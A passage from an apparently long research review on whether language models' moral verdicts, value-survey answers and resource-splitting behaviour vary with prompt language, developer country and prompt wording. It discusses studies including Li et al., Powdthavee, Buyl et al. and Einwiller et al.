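Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning language matters about twice as much as story language. This is true of how harsh the models are overall, but story language matters at least as much for individual verdicts, which are what someone asking about a single dispute cares about. If a change of language turns ten "wrong" verdicts into "not wrong" and ten others the opposite way, the overall rate stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed.

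The twofold difference also depends partly on models that did not follow the instructions. Baidu's Ernie never reasoned in English about the Chinese cases, although it was instructed to. Among the six models that nearly always followed them, the reasoning language changed the rate of "wrong" verdicts about 1.5 times as much as the story language did.

Reasoning in Chinese generally made the models more lenient. Li and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority. The order of these weights stayed much the same across the four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. They therefore describe the difference as a change in severity rather than in values.

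Even the change in severity may not come from language alone. The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as "a native Chinese speaker", which could encourage it to play a role. In one Reddit story, the writer and their partner asked the writer's sister and her husband, who were staying with them, to stop showering together. The model blamed the writer in its English verdict but not in its Chinese verdict, where it mentioned that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, though nothing in the story suggests that the family is Chinese.

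The translations sometimes also moved the stories to China. In one, YouTube became the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and a text message became a WeChat message. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models. Reasoning language again had about twice the effect on the rate of "wrong" verdicts. The rate fell by 2.6 points from all-English to all-Chinese prompts, compared with 5.6 points with the original translations, but this difference could be due to chance.

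### Bribery and tax evasion in nine languages

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested a more specific cultural explanation. Paying a bribe may seem more acceptable to people who live with corrupt officials and unreliable courts. If their language reflects that experience, a model should judge bribery more leniently in that language.

The nine languages were Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian and Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 rated how acceptable an action was on a scale from 1 to 5. Powdthavee preregistered both experiments, recording the predictions and planned tests before collecting the data.

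In the first experiment, the stories about bribery, protest, whistleblowing, nepotism and tax evasion stated the institutional problem openly. None of the predictions held. The standard deviation of a story's average rating across languages was 0.19 points for these stories and 0.20 for personal dilemmas that did not depend on institutions. Language explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation among the 48,128 ratings.

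One of the personal dilemmas resembles the siblings' dispute over their inheritance. A person who cared for a dying parent manages the estate and secretly takes about twice as much as each of two siblings. The secrecy makes this a poor test of the split, since a model could condemn the secrecy and still favor a larger share for the carer.

The second experiment added versions that did not specify how well the institutions worked. In the explicit version of one story, a driver pays a police officer to drop a false charge, knowing that people who contest such charges rarely succeed. In the ambiguous version, the driver knows only that outcomes vary. Powdthavee suspected that explicitly mentioning institutional failure triggers a uniform response that the models learned in post-training, and that ambiguity would reveal differences between languages.

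The main test did not confirm this. Ratings varied slightly more between languages for the ambiguous stories than for the explicit ones, with an average standard deviation of 0.18 points against 0.15, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The ambiguous stories varied significantly more than the personal dilemmas, while the explicit stories did not, but this does not show a significant difference between the ambiguous and explicit stories.

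Translation could also explain some of the variation. The ambiguous stories had one translation per language, while the results for the other stories were averaged over two versions, which tends to reduce the effect of any single wording.

Powdthavee also predicted that ratings would differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions, as measured by indices of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. For the ambiguous stories, the correlation between institutional differences and rating differences across all 36 language pairs was 0.16, which was not significant. Without Chinese, it rose to 0.52 and became significant. Powdthavee decided to exclude Chinese only after seeing the results, and so treats the stronger correlation as a hypothesis to test in a new experiment. Hindi also fits the theory poorly, because it produced the most lenient ratings even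 though Bengali speakers' institutions score worse on corruption.

The correlation was significantly higher for ambiguous stories than for explicit ones, even with Chinese included. But the test treats the 36 language pairs as independent, although they come from only nine languages, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

The clearest language effect appeared in one model, DeepSeek V3. In the first experiment, it gave the institutional stories an average rating of 2.36 in Mandarin, compared with 2.84 for four American models. In English the gap was less than half as large, at 2.71 against 2.94. In the second experiment, DeepSeek was again stricter on these stories in Mandarin, but not on the personal dilemmas. Powdthavee suspects that the cause is moderation of politically sensitive content. If so, the difference comes from how DeepSeek prepared its model and might not appear in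 other models trained on the same Chinese text.

### An older experiment in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models, all now old, whom a self-driving car should spare, using Google Translate to put the questions into 107 languages. They compared the models' answers with human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with about 40 million responses. The models didn't seem to do worst in languages with little training text, although they should if weak competence causes language gaps.

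The researchers compared models with people on six preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or more lives over fewer. Their misalignment score measures the distance between the two sets of preferences and ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 2.45. For most models, the score did not correlate significantly with how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models closest to human preferences, scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

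This is weak evidence against the competence explanation, because the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hindi has far more speakers than German but less text on the web. A model that does not understand the questions can also get a better misalignment score than one that does. Suppose people favour one side 65 percent of the time on each of the six preferences. A model that picks at random favours each side half the time and scores √(6 × 0.15²), or about 0.37. A model that always picks the side most people favour scores √(6 × 0.35²), or about 0.86, so the random model looks better aligned.

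Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over animals in most languages, but spared animals more often in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. It could have learned a greater concern for animals from text in those languages, or it could have misread some of the questions, so the result may not reflect a cultural difference.

### Competence, culture and wording

The large gaps in these experiments are more likely to reflect competence than cultural content. Farid and colleagues found the lowest scores in Hindi and Arabic, where some models matched local answers less often than guessing would, but other models from the same families did not have this problem. The more capable models that Powdthavee tested gave similar average ratings across nine languages. Cultural content may still have small effects, but no experiment has clearly separated them from the effects of translation, role-playing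 or a developer's moderation.

Poor command of a language is a less convincing explanation for the verdicts that changed between English and Chinese in Li and colleagues' experiment, because several of those models come from Chinese developers and handle both languages well. Some of those changes may come from rewording alone. When Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each question in the same language, fewer than four of the five answers agreed in about 24 percent of cases. Li and colleagues did not report a comparison with paraphrased English stories.

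Getting a model to reason in the local language also seems to do little by itself to bring its judgments closer to local ones. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that adapts culture-specific cases instead of translating them directly. Its method for improving moral reasoning made three small models reason in the language of the question more often, by 62 percentage points on average, but raised their scores by only 3.7 points. The largest gain, for one model in Malay, was about 13 points.

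To detect cultural content, researchers would have to check whether a model's verdicts change between languages mainly on cases where speakers of those languages disagree. None of these experiments reports that comparison. The two Llama models that matched Hindi speakers about as well as English speakers would be good candidates for it, because a change in their verdicts is less likely to be a mistake.

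## National origin of a model and the values of its country's people

If developers passed their country's values on to their models, Chinese models would answer moral questions more like Chinese people, and American models more like Americans. To test this, researchers need answers from people in both countries.

### Ten Chinese and ten American models

A December 2025 study, the first large comparison of this kind, gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. One was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. It has six statements on each of six subjects: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The other consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, in which respondents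 rate how justifiable actions such as divorce or corporal punishment are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The models answered in English and Chinese. Some prompts gave the model a persona, such as "You are from China" or "You are from the USA", and others gave no persona.

The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how close a model's answers were to a person's. Ratings and offers of money are never negative, which pushes the score up even when two respondents rank the items in opposite orders. Subtracting each respondent's own average corrects this. For example, if one respondent rates three items 4, 3 and 2 and another rates them 1, 3 and 5, their cosine similarity is 0.72. After the subtraction, the ratings become 1, 0 and −1 for the first and −2, 0 and 2 for the second, and the similarity falls to −1.

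The researchers evidently made an adjustment of this kind, because their average similarity on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire was 0.21, and raw ratings between 1 and 5 cannot produce a cosine below about 0.38. After the adjustment, the score is the correlation between the person's ratings and the model's. It measures whether the person and the model put the items in a similar order with similar spacing, but not how strongly either endorses the items overall.

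To separate the effects of the person's nationality and the model's origin, the researchers fitted a regression:

similarity = b₀ + b₁ × nationality + b₂ × origin + b₃ × nationality × origin

Nationality and origin are each coded as +0.5 for China and −0.5 for the United States. The coefficient b₁ is the average difference in similarity between Chinese and American respondents. The interaction coefficient b₃ measures how much that difference depends on the model's country of origin, so it tests whether models resemble people from the country where they were developed.

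On the World Values Survey, b₁ was −0.30 and the interaction term, b₃, was 0.03. American models' similarity to Chinese respondents was therefore about 0.315 lower than their similarity to Americans (−0.30 − 0.015). For Chinese models the gap was 0.285, about a tenth smaller. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the interaction was not statistically significant, and every model was again closer to Americans.

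The prompt language cannot explain the tilt, because this analysis compared Chinese respondents with the models' answers in Chinese. The analysis excluded five models, including Claude 4 and GPT-4o, because they refused some World Values Survey questions on all 20 attempts. That left eight Chinese models and seven American ones.

In the Moral Foundations results, the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. This can happen when people in one country differ more among themselves than people in the other, because no single set of ratings is then close to most of them. A model could score as "American" partly for that reason, but this doesn't fully explain the results, because each of the twenty models tilted substantially more toward Americans than the average Chinese ratings did.

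### Language, persona and origin compared

A second regression tested whether a model was more similar to respondents when its prompt language, persona or developer's country matched theirs. The table gives the average gain in similarity from each type of match.

| | Moral Foundations | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Developer's country | 0.004 | 0.008 |

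Language and persona each had about four or five times the effect of origin. On the World Values Survey, switching from English to Chinese moved a model 0.042 closer to Chinese respondents and, because the regression treats the two countries symmetrically, 0.042 further from Americans. This narrows the 0.30 gap between the two distances by 0.084, a little over a quarter. Replacing an American persona with a Chinese one narrows it by 0.076, and having a Chinese developer narrows it by only 0.016. All three changes together would still leave the models closer to Americans.

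The published margins of error for these coefficients are tiny because they count every pairing of a person with a model as an observation. The precision of the origin effect depends on the number of models, and twenty models from fewer than twenty companies are too few to estimate a difference of 0.008 with any precision. A different choice of models might well have removed or reversed the difference.

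A persona worked better on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire when it matched the developer's country, but on the World Values Survey it worked better when it did not. On that survey, telling an American model it was Chinese shifted its answers slightly more than telling a Chinese model the same thing. The opposite would be more likely if Chinese models had latent Chinese values that a persona could bring out.

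Tao, Viberg and Baker found more favourable evidence on personas. Asking GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. This is an easier test, because a model's answers can move closer to a country's and still be far from them, as with the Chinese personas. A persona also draws on what a model has learned about Chinese people, which it may not apply when someone asks for advice without mentioning a nationality.

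### Equality and proportionality

The Equality and Proportionality scales are the closest to questions about division. Equality statements are about whether everyone should receive the same, and Proportionality statements are about whether people who contribute more should receive more.

Neither scale helps explain why the models were closer to Americans. When the researchers removed each scale in turn and recalculated the similarities, only removing Care reduced this tilt, by 0.056 out of 0.175, or about a third. The models and American respondents rated statements about care highest, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Chinese and American models did not differ in how they rated these statements.

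Removing the Equality statements lowered the models' similarity to people by 0.035, averaged over both countries, so models and people agreed relatively well on those statements. Leaving out Loyalty and Authority, on which they agreed less well, raised the similarity.

On the World Values Survey, the tilt came mostly from four questions. Chinese respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as less justifiable than the models and Americans did, and rated corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without entitlement as more justifiable. Only the benefits question concerns who gets what, and it is about cheating rather than how large a share should be. Chinese models even seemed to rate homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had absorbed Chinese public opinion.

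Ratings on these scales would not determine how a respondent would divide something in any case. Someone can give 4 out of 5 to both equal shares and rewards for contribution, because the questionnaire doesn't require a choice between them. Two respondents with identical ratings could weigh the two principles differently when they do have to choose, as in dividing an estate between a carer and her brother.

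### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude, for example, rated its description of Edward Snowden "neutral". They chose this method over questionnaires because models' answers to direct questions about values change with the wording and may not reflect ordinary use.

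The team labelled each figure with political positions, using 61 tags such as equality, free markets or support for the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. The ratings varied with both the model's region and the prompt language. Western models gave relatively favourable ratings to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, and Russian models to those associated with Russia and with nationalisation. The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest.

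The starkest contrast was between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than the Chinese models did, while the Chinese models gave much higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The two groups differ in both developer and language, so this contrast alone is not enough to tell which one matters. The comparisons by region average over the languages, so they are better evidence of an effect of origin.

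Even these comparisons rest on few models. Four came from China and two from Arab countries. The two Arab models had 9 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), while Meta's largest model in the experiment had 405 billion. Small models may describe lesser-known people badly, although Buyl and colleagues filtered out descriptions that did not match Wikipedia. Each model also rated its own text, so two models could write equally warm descriptions and rate them differently.

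Models from the same country also differed widely. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends of the American range, with Gemini more favourable to progressive figures. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, while Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to figures who support the United States and Europe, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those who support China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one, which could explain the difference.

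### Why the two results can both be right

Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, while the twenty-model comparison tested which population each model resembled. On a scale with the average Chinese person at 0 and the average American at 10, American models might sit at 9 and Chinese models at 7. All of them would be closer to the average American, but the Chinese models would be nearer to the average Chinese person than the American models are. The small interaction on the World Values Survey fits this pattern, with a much narrower gap between the two groups of models.

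The subject matter explains more, because opinions about Hong Kong politicians involve the Chinese state directly and opinions about divorce mostly do not. According to the research institute CEIAS, DeepSeek V3.2 follows the Chinese government's official positions even on questions about press freedom in the United States or human rights in Estonia. A developer that trains a model to do this is following the government, whose positions may be quite different from the views of the country's people.

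Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested the effects of topic, prompt language and model origin together. They wrote 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese asking models to write about 60 political issues from American and Chinese national news. Prompt language had a larger effect than model origin on responses about China-related issues, especially sovereignty and human rights. Origin was the better predictor of responses about American governance and foreign policy. Testing only one of these sets of topics would have been misleading about which factor matters more.

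The language effect on Chinese topics also appears in American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enters training data and can influence models' answers about China, so an American model can repeat views in one language that its developer doesn't share.

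Part of the conflict remains, because Western models in the experiment by Buyl and colleagues were also relatively favourable to figures associated with equality and minority groups, which are not specifically Chinese subjects. The twenty-model comparison included no Arab or Russian models, so it cannot show whether those would also have been closer to Americans than to people in their own countries.

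### Four older models and thirty students

The answer can depend on the human comparison chosen, even within one experiment. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, gave 472 moral scenarios in Chinese, each with two options, to two Chinese models, ChatGLM2-6B and Ernie-Bot-turbo, and two American ones, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Thirty Chinese university students answered the same questions.

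The American models matched the students' choices best. But when Liu and colleagues inferred from these choices how each respondent ranked moral principles such as honesty, care and respect, ChatGLM's ranking was closest to the students'. The researchers suggest that ChatGLM and the students share a cultural background.

A simpler explanation is that the ranking compared the students with only ChatGLM's more confident answers. The models scored their certainty about each choice from 1 to 3, and the researchers excluded choices scored 1 from the ranking. ChatGLM gave that score to 43 percent of its choices, and the other three models never gave it.

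The American models' better match on choices could likewise reflect ability more than values. In a separate test using words that a Chinese dictionary classes as immoral, GPT-3.5 Turbo called 93 percent of them immoral, Gemini 85 percent, ChatGLM 74 percent and Ernie 69 percent. When the researchers added a negative to the question, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were consistent 84 percent of the time and Ernie's 53 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also written the scenarios and their options, which may have given it an advantage.

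Liu and colleagues describe the Chinese models as leaning towards collectivism, partly because Ernie gave high priority to public safety and social order. The students hardly fit that description. Their ten highest-ranked principles included honesty, charity, personal dignity and marital loyalty, but not social order. They also left out equity, the principle closest to division. ChatGLM, the model whose ranking best matched the students', had equity in its top ten both when the characters in the scenarios were men and when they were women.

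### GPT and ERNIE in English and Chinese

A 2025 experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Doris Zhang tested whether the same model shows different cultural tendencies in different languages. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 answered tests from cultural psychology 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026). Psychologists have used these tests to show that people in East Asia tend to stress relationships and context, while people in the West tend to stress the individual and formal logic.

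Both models' answers differed between Chinese and English as expected. In Chinese, they chose circles that overlapped more to represent a person's relationship with family or colleagues, and attributed behaviour more to circumstances than to personality. They were also more likely to reject a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, such as that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. When asked to choose an advertising slogan, they more often picked one about protecting the family, whereas in English they favoured slogans about personal benefit.

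The American and the Chinese model shifted the same way, so the experiment supports an effect of language rather than of origin. This fits the twenty-model comparison, in which prompting in Chinese brought models closer to Chinese people, though still not very close. Telling a model in an English prompt that it was an average person born and living in China had much the same effect as switching to Chinese.

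Lu and Zhang call the effects medium to large by the standards of behavioural science, but those standards are a poor fit for repeated answers from one model. Effect-size measures usually divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers. Among people, that spread reflects how much individuals differ, but among 100 runs of one model it reflects only how much randomness the model uses. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, a trivial difference can therefore count as a large effect.

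Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, challenged the finding with eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, ERNIE 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The original tasks had 4 to 12 questions each. Sun and Wang used 30 to 60 in each of their four main experiments and found no overall effect of language or origin. A few models responded to language in particular tasks, including GPT-4.1 in two, but none did so in every task.

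This weakens the case for stable cultural tendencies, though it does not show that the original results were wrong. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones and asked the models to justify each answer. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models in both languages to respond as an "average Chinese person". That instruction could have hidden a language effect, since a similar one had made GPT-4 and ERNIE answer in English much as they did in Chinese. The newer models may also vary less between languages than GPT-4 did.

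### Whether language preserves differences between populations

A model whose answers change with the language might still fail to reproduce how populations differ. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart in the languages interviewers had used in each country, then combined its answers into a score for each country, weighted by the number of interviews in each language.

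The model's answers varied substantially between languages, but they matched human answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest were smaller in the model's answers than among people. Differences within each group were mostly the same as among people or slightly larger.

The design produces some of this convergence. In Kenya, 86 percent of the interviews were in English, so the model's score for Kenya is largely its score for Britain. Argentina, Chile and Mexico all get the score for Spanish, regardless of their people's views. No model could distinguish these countries by language alone, which is a reason not to treat language as a stand-in for culture.

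Convergence also depended on the subject:

- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries in every language. This accounts for most of the overall convergence.
- On tax cheating, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims, it condemned the behaviour almost everywhere, more severely than people do.
- On political violence, its answers varied *more* between countries than people's did, and were generally more permissive.

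Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries on the first group of questions. This is hard to reconcile with their other results. People in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these behaviours, so a model that answers like them should be more permissive than people elsewhere. The finding that the model's answers cluster near WEIRD values does not depend on that description.

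The results for political violence show why variation between languages is not evidence of cultural knowledge. People in nearly all countries reject political violence, yet the model's answers differed between languages. Vicario and colleagues suspect that the answers depend on how the model interprets the phrase. It might, for instance, take the phrase to mean a riot in one language and an assassination in another.

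### From survey answers to dividing resources

Similarity to American survey answers is weak evidence about how models divide things, because the American tilt came largely from care, sexuality and punishment, and the two scales about distribution did not contribute to it. A model could share American views on divorce without sharing American views on how to divide an inheritance.

Models and people can agree on a relevant moral question and still make different allocations. In the kidney experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, they gave almost identical ratings of a patient's responsibility but allocated the kidney differently. Models from the same country can also choose very different shares, as the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5 did in the dictator game.

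A model's resemblance to Americans would also predict very little about its offers in the ultimatum game, because human proposers' offers do not differ between regions. The lottery experiment by Almås and colleagues would be a better test, because people in China, the United States and Norway behave differently in it. If models divide money as Americans do, both Chinese and American models should take more from the lottery winner than Chinese people do, but less than Norwegians do. If they equalise the pay almost every time, they are closer to Norwegians, even if their answers about divorce resemble those of Americans.

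## Shared training and prompt wording as sources of agreement

Separately developed models often give similar survey answers, moral verdicts and splits of windfall money, but none of these results shows why they agree.

For the siblings dividing the inheritance, the value of a second assistant's opinion depends on why it agrees with the first. A second recommendation of 60 percent for the carer would add a good deal if each assistant had worked through the case, but almost nothing if both were repeating a rule of thumb from the same web pages.

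### Five possible causes

Developers all draw heavily on the public web, so their training texts overlap. Post-training may also make models' answers more similar, for example by rewarding answers that sound fair. Some models learn from another model's outputs, either by design or because those outputs have spread across the web. The dictator and ultimatum games appear in many papers and textbooks, so a model may recognise the game and recall the usual result. Models may also reach the same answer by reasoning independently.

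| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping training text | Models already agree before post-training |
| Similar post-training | Agreement rises when each developer post-trains its model |
| Training on another model's outputs | A model shares odd mistakes with its "teacher" but not with others |
| Memory of famous experiments | Agreement falls when the same problem comes in an unfamiliar story |
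| Independent reasoning | Agreement survives irrelevant changes, and answers move together when a relevant fact changes |

Reasoning and shared training can together produce agreement, since models that reason to an answer may have learned how to reason from the same textbooks. Searching training data for exact matches, as Farid and colleagues did, cannot separate the two causes, because a text can influence a model without the model repeating it.

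An even split of a windfall is a particularly poor test, since all five causes would produce it. Researchers can still check whether the agreement persists when the wording changes.

### Dictator games with different wording

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of an instruction to split $10 and gave each version to eight models ten times. The models were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. In separate tests, the researchers varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, sometimes using litres of water or kilograms of rice.

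Most of the models usually split the sum evenly, whatever the setting, whereas people give about 28 percent on average. When the models split it unevenly, they tended to give away more than half, except for Qwen, which was more likely to keep the larger share.

DeepSeek and Claude rarely moved from an even split, but the amount Gemini gave changed sharply with small changes in wording. Gemini was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both names refer to the same currency and fairness gives no reason to treat them differently.

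Einwiller and colleagues also tried the system prompts of four real products. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's much longer prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models more generous, and the prompt for xAI's Grok did the same to Gemini, GPT and Llama. Anthropic's prompt had no clear effect. (The researchers also describe DeepSeek as nearly constant in every setting, which is hard to reconcile with its shift under its own company's prompt.)

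One company's prompt can therefore change how another company's model divides money. Hidden instructions may be the only reason two chatbots disagree, or the reason they agree. The researchers published these results as charts without reporting the average amount given, so readers can't precisely compare the effect of a prompt with the difference between two models.

The models may split evenly because post-training taught them that fairness is the safe answer. Another possible explanation is that a model has no goals of its own and no use for $10, so it loses nothing by giving half away. The models may then agree because none of them is tempted, as people are, to keep the money. Models do change their offers in the ultimatum game when they advise a person instead of playing for themselves, but some offer more and others less.

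Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, had ten models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, Microsoft and OpenAI each play 10,000 dictator games as a person whose age, sex, income, personality type and other traits were chosen at random for each game. Most of the models usually gave either nothing or half, while people's gifts vary more. The models therefore agree to some extent, but in a particular game one may give nothing while another gives half.

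The situation had largely similar effects on giving across the models. Eight of the ten gave significantly more to a stranger they would meet afterwards. The giver's traits had less consistent effects. Richer personas gave more with four of the Gemma and Llama models and less with Qwen2.5 72B, while income made no significant difference with the other five. The same trait could also have opposite effects in models from the same developer. Introverted personas gave less with the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models but more with the middle one.

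Ma added DeepSeek-R1-70B as a check, and it was the only other model whose introverts gave more. DeepSeek built it on a Llama model, so the effect may come from Llama. One match among fourteen measured effects could also be a coincidence. DeepSeek-70B was also unusually lenient about the pirates' shares, which shows that a shared origin does not guarantee similar judgments.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often changes to the prompt altered models' answers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and two small Llama and Qwen models made five decisions, four about sharing money and one about risk. Adding a persona significantly changed a model's average answer in about 36 percent of 280 comparisons. Replacing a free answer with multiple choice changed it in 11 of 20.

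These counts do not measure the size of the changes. GPT-4o gave exactly $50 of its $100 in all 100 baseline dictator games, so even a small departure could be statistically significant. Wang and colleagues note that a list of options may trigger a model's memory of its training text. But most of their lists went up in steps of 5, so a model that would have answered 33 had to change its answer even if the list triggered no such memory.

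### Features linked to giving in one Llama model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the internal causes of sharing in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. It uses sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas.

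The model gave 49.1 percent when the prompt described it as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1 percent when an otherwise identical prompt described it as "a selfish decision maker." With no description, it gave 46.4 percent.

The researchers compared the model's activity under the two prompts, repeated the comparison with eight reworded pairs, and selected 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the generous prompts from the selfish ones. These make up 0.024 percent of all features and are most common around layer 20 of 32.

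To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues kept the "generous" prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the "selfish" run. Replacing 328 features that were relatively active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning lowered the average gift by 10.3 points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number of features associated with quicker judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points.

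They then combined the features into a single adjustment and applied it while the model played with no description. The adjustment moved gifts towards half in the generous direction and towards zero in the selfish one. It also worked in other games. In the trust game, where an investor decides how much money to entrust to another player, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent with the generous adjustment and fell to 2.8 percent with the selfish one. Answers to three number puzzles with no social content hardly changed.

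This is evidence against the idea that the model merely recalls a stored answer to the dictator game. Memory could still play a part, because the other games are famous too, and the model could have learned from the same literature how players usually behave in all of them. The features also come from contrasting two instructions, so they may represent being told to act generously or selfishly. Something else may lead the model to share almost equally when it isn't told how to behave.

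The experiment tested only Llama, so it cannot explain why models from different developers agree. Looking for similar features in other companies' models would show whether they reach an even split in similar ways. Testing Llama before post-training would show whether post-training produced the features.

As a rough comparison, changing one word in the experiment moved this model's gift by 27 points, while two American models in the dictator game run by Polachek and colleagues differed by about 21 points on average. However, the word "selfish" is practically an instruction, so neutral changes in wording are a fairer comparison.

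### Verdicts on the same story told differently

The best data for such a comparison come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who rewrote 2,939 Reddit conflicts in several ways without changing the underlying dispute. Some versions had small edits, such as an added sentence about the weather. Others changed the viewpoint by telling the story in the third person or removing the forum's jargon. A third group added a sentence meant to influence the verdict, such as one saying that the writer's friends had taken a side.

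| Change | Verdicts that differed (%) |
|---|---|
| Small edit | 7.5 |
| Sentence meant to persuade | 10.8 |
| Different viewpoint | 24.3 |
| Different model, same original story | 29.2 |

Changing the viewpoint altered a verdict almost as often as changing the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect of small edits to randomness, because in 8.3 percent of cases a model's three verdicts on the original story were not all the same. But usually only one of the three differed from the majority, so randomness alone would change about 3 percent of verdicts. The small edits therefore probably had some effect too.

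Changes to the instructions mattered about as much, at least in a sample of 100 original stories chosen to include more of the unusual verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Giving the models the story with no instructions changed 55 percent of verdicts overall. That figure is probably too high, because another model sorted the free-form replies into five categories and matched human raters only about half the time.

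Rewriting the stories changed individual verdicts, but the average rate at which two models agreed rose by only 0.6 points across all the rewritten stories. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the story ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four blamed him.

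Most of these models agreed with each other on each version, but their conclusion about the man reversed between the two. The new ending might reveal something about his attitude, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, if a phrase shifts several models' verdicts in the same direction, consulting more of those models will not correct for its effect.

The models agreed least on the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. In a separate test, models that reason at length before answering gave the same verdict 82 percent of the time on stories that prompted little rechecking of their conclusions, but only 25 percent of the time on stories that prompted a lot.

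### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claim that language models respond alike is based on open-ended requests rather than division or fairness judgments. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 such requests, including writing a metaphor about time or a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings using cosine similarity.

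The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some answers shared whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data sources and training on machine-written text may explain the similarity, but they did not test either explanation.

How striking these scores are depends on the baseline. Answers to two unrelated requests usually have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a stricter baseline, which uses pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other might compare it to a thief.

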